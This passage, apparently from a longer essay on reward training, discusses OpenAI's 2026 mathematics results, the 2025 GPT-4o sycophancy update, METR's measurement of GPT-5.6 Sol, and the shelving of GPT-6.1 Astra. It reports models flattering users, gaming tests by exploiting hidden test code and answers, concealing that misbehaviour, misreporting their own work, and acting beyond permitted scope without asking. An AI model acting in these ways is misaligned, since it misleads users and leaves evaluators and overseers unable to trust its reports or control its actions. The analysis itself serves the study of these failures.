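By late November 2026, mathematicians had commented on the collection as a whole, but no public list of independently confirmed results seems to have appeared. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, and that the group said its involvement did not validate the results.

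Even a formalised proof can take a long time to be accepted. In September, OpenAI published the same model's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model worked on it for about 88 hours, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, calls it "apparently" solved but still wants to review the proof. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the model did not discover all of the solution itself.

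### Correct but hard to read

Some mathematicians found the manuscripts almost impossible to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert, a colleague of the article's writer, who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, and noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

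In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the small models' writing also became harder to read when only their final answers earned reward. The same may have happened here, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it rewarded clear writing. The writing may also be poor because the model had few good examples of how to explain such results, or because OpenAI released what it calls raw research data without much editing.

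The reactions also suggest that training on approval could penalise true answers as well as reward flattering ones. When Information Age asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, the model called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". If that result is correct, training the mathematics model on GPT-5.6 Sol's approval would have penalised a true discovery, just as a hurried human editor would have. If the result is wrong, the weaker model caught an error that OpenAI missed. Only checking the proof can settle whether the result is correct.

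### What is known about the mathematics model's training

OpenAI's announcement of the manuscripts doesn't describe how it trained the model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, training began on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, the company was claiming more than 100 solved problems. These dates show how fast the work went but not what the training rewarded.

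In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation when answering. OpenAI may have trained the 2026 model in a similar way, but the training score could still have come from different sources. Known answers or a proof checker would make this verified-outcome training, while another model's opinion of a written argument would make it approval training.

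The release is therefore strong evidence of what a modern training process can produce, at least for the results with Lean proofs, but weak evidence of which part of the process was responsible. It also doesn't show whether reward training adds ability, because there is no matching test of the model from before that training. The knowledge may not have been latent either, because a model that reasons for three hours can work out things it didn't know when it started.

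Outsiders can't yet repeat the original runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. That doubt is about how much help the model had, which doesn't affect whether a Lean proof is valid.

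### The GPT-4o update

For approval training, OpenAI has named a change that it thinks contributed to a specific fault. On 24 April 2025, it began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

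In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that after imitation training, OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

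The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI had described such clicks in its first account as a normal part of training its models, so they may have influenced earlier versions too. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

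A small shift in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the main signal and 1 − w the weight on clicks, the frank reply scores higher when:

0.2 × w > 0.4 × (1 − w)

The frank reply therefore scores higher only when w is above two-thirds. At 80%, it scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.58. At 60%, they score 0.62 and 0.66, so training favours flattery. Two changes that each lowered w by 10 percentage points from 80% would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would lower it to 60%. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so this example only shows how changes that seemed safe one at a time could have caused trouble in combination.

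### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

That trial had much the same weakness as the new reward because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will also do well in a test that counts those clicks. Lang and colleagues' theorem covers this situation in general terms.

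Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts were using a different standard from the users, so their unease provided information that clicks from more users could not have.

OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published separate tests of each. Its early assessment was only that each change may have played a part. Still, this case supports a causal link better than a survey of finished chatbots would, because the fault appeared with a known change in training, and OpenAI restored more balanced behaviour by reverting to the previous version. The explanation also agrees with laboratory studies in which people sometimes preferred answers that matched their own views.

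The case is weaker evidence about hidden knowledge. OpenAI describes these updates as new post-training, so the two versions probably shared most of their knowledge from pretraining, and the flattering one may well have been able to give the more balanced answers. But nobody published a test that first established the model's knowledge of a user's situation and then counted its false statements.

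To remedy this, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help when people regret advice they liked at first. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, so it would not correct advice whose harm the user never discovers. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to hold back a model that behaved badly, even if trial users liked the model.

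### Counting the cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol

Flattery doesn't affect the scores of a program that checks finished work, but a capable model may find a way to pass without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled long software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

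GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to get a reliable result. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

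The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts. The last column of the table adds an invented example in which a model attempts a task eight times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats successfully four times.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Success rate in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 of 8, or 25% |
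| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given | 6 of 8, or 75% |

None of these rules gives the model's real ability. Counting cheats as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so the two higher estimates also extrapolate far beyond anything METR tested. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It expects the model's software and research abilities not to be significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark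 results that OpenAI shared.

If a developer rewarded a model for passing tests during training and didn't notice such tricks, the model would learn to use them. This is a plausible explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, but METR doesn't claim to have shown it. METR also thinks the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a version described as "railfree", but neither was a copy from earlier in training that could reveal when the cheating began. Without such a copy, it is hard to tell whether the model learned to cheat from being rewarded for it or has an ordinary tendency to look for the easiest way to satisfy the instructions.

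A model can also cheat without lying, for example by exploiting a bug and saying so, though a high score earned this way still misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of ability. But METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR based this finding on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI disclosed to it.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review didn't change any of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. The post is less independent than an ordinary academic study, although its main finding is unflattering to OpenAI.

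### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Three months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

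According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

A reward for finishing tasks could produce both changes. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for stopping to ask permission, and nobody scores its report of what it did. Training will make it more persistent and teach it to go ahead without permission whenever asking would leave the task unfinished. An inaccurate report would not lower its reward, and would raise it if the report led an evaluator to count an unfinished task as complete. This fits the published description, but OpenAI has not said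 that it used such a reward.

When OpenAI announced the decision, it had not identified the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Keeping the base model suggests that OpenAI thinks later training can fix the problem. It doesn't show that later training caused the problem, because reward can also suppress a habit that a model acquired another way. As with rewarded confessions, the plan depends on evaluators who can tell whether an agent's account of its work is true.

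OpenAI's finding is somewhat more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest, as OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But the press reports describe the direction of the change without giving a rate for either model, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the change was.

The result can't be compared with METR's either. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.1 Astra described its actions accurately and stayed within its authority, while METR counted attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat on programming tasks. The customer-service test in which GPT-5.5 never lied measured false statements about what a customer was owed. These results therefore don't show how the three models rank in honesty, or whether OpenAI's models are becoming more or less honest. Finding out would require running the same test on successive models, with the same instructions and judge. Including copies saved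 before and after reinforcement learning would also help show whether the reward was responsible for any change.
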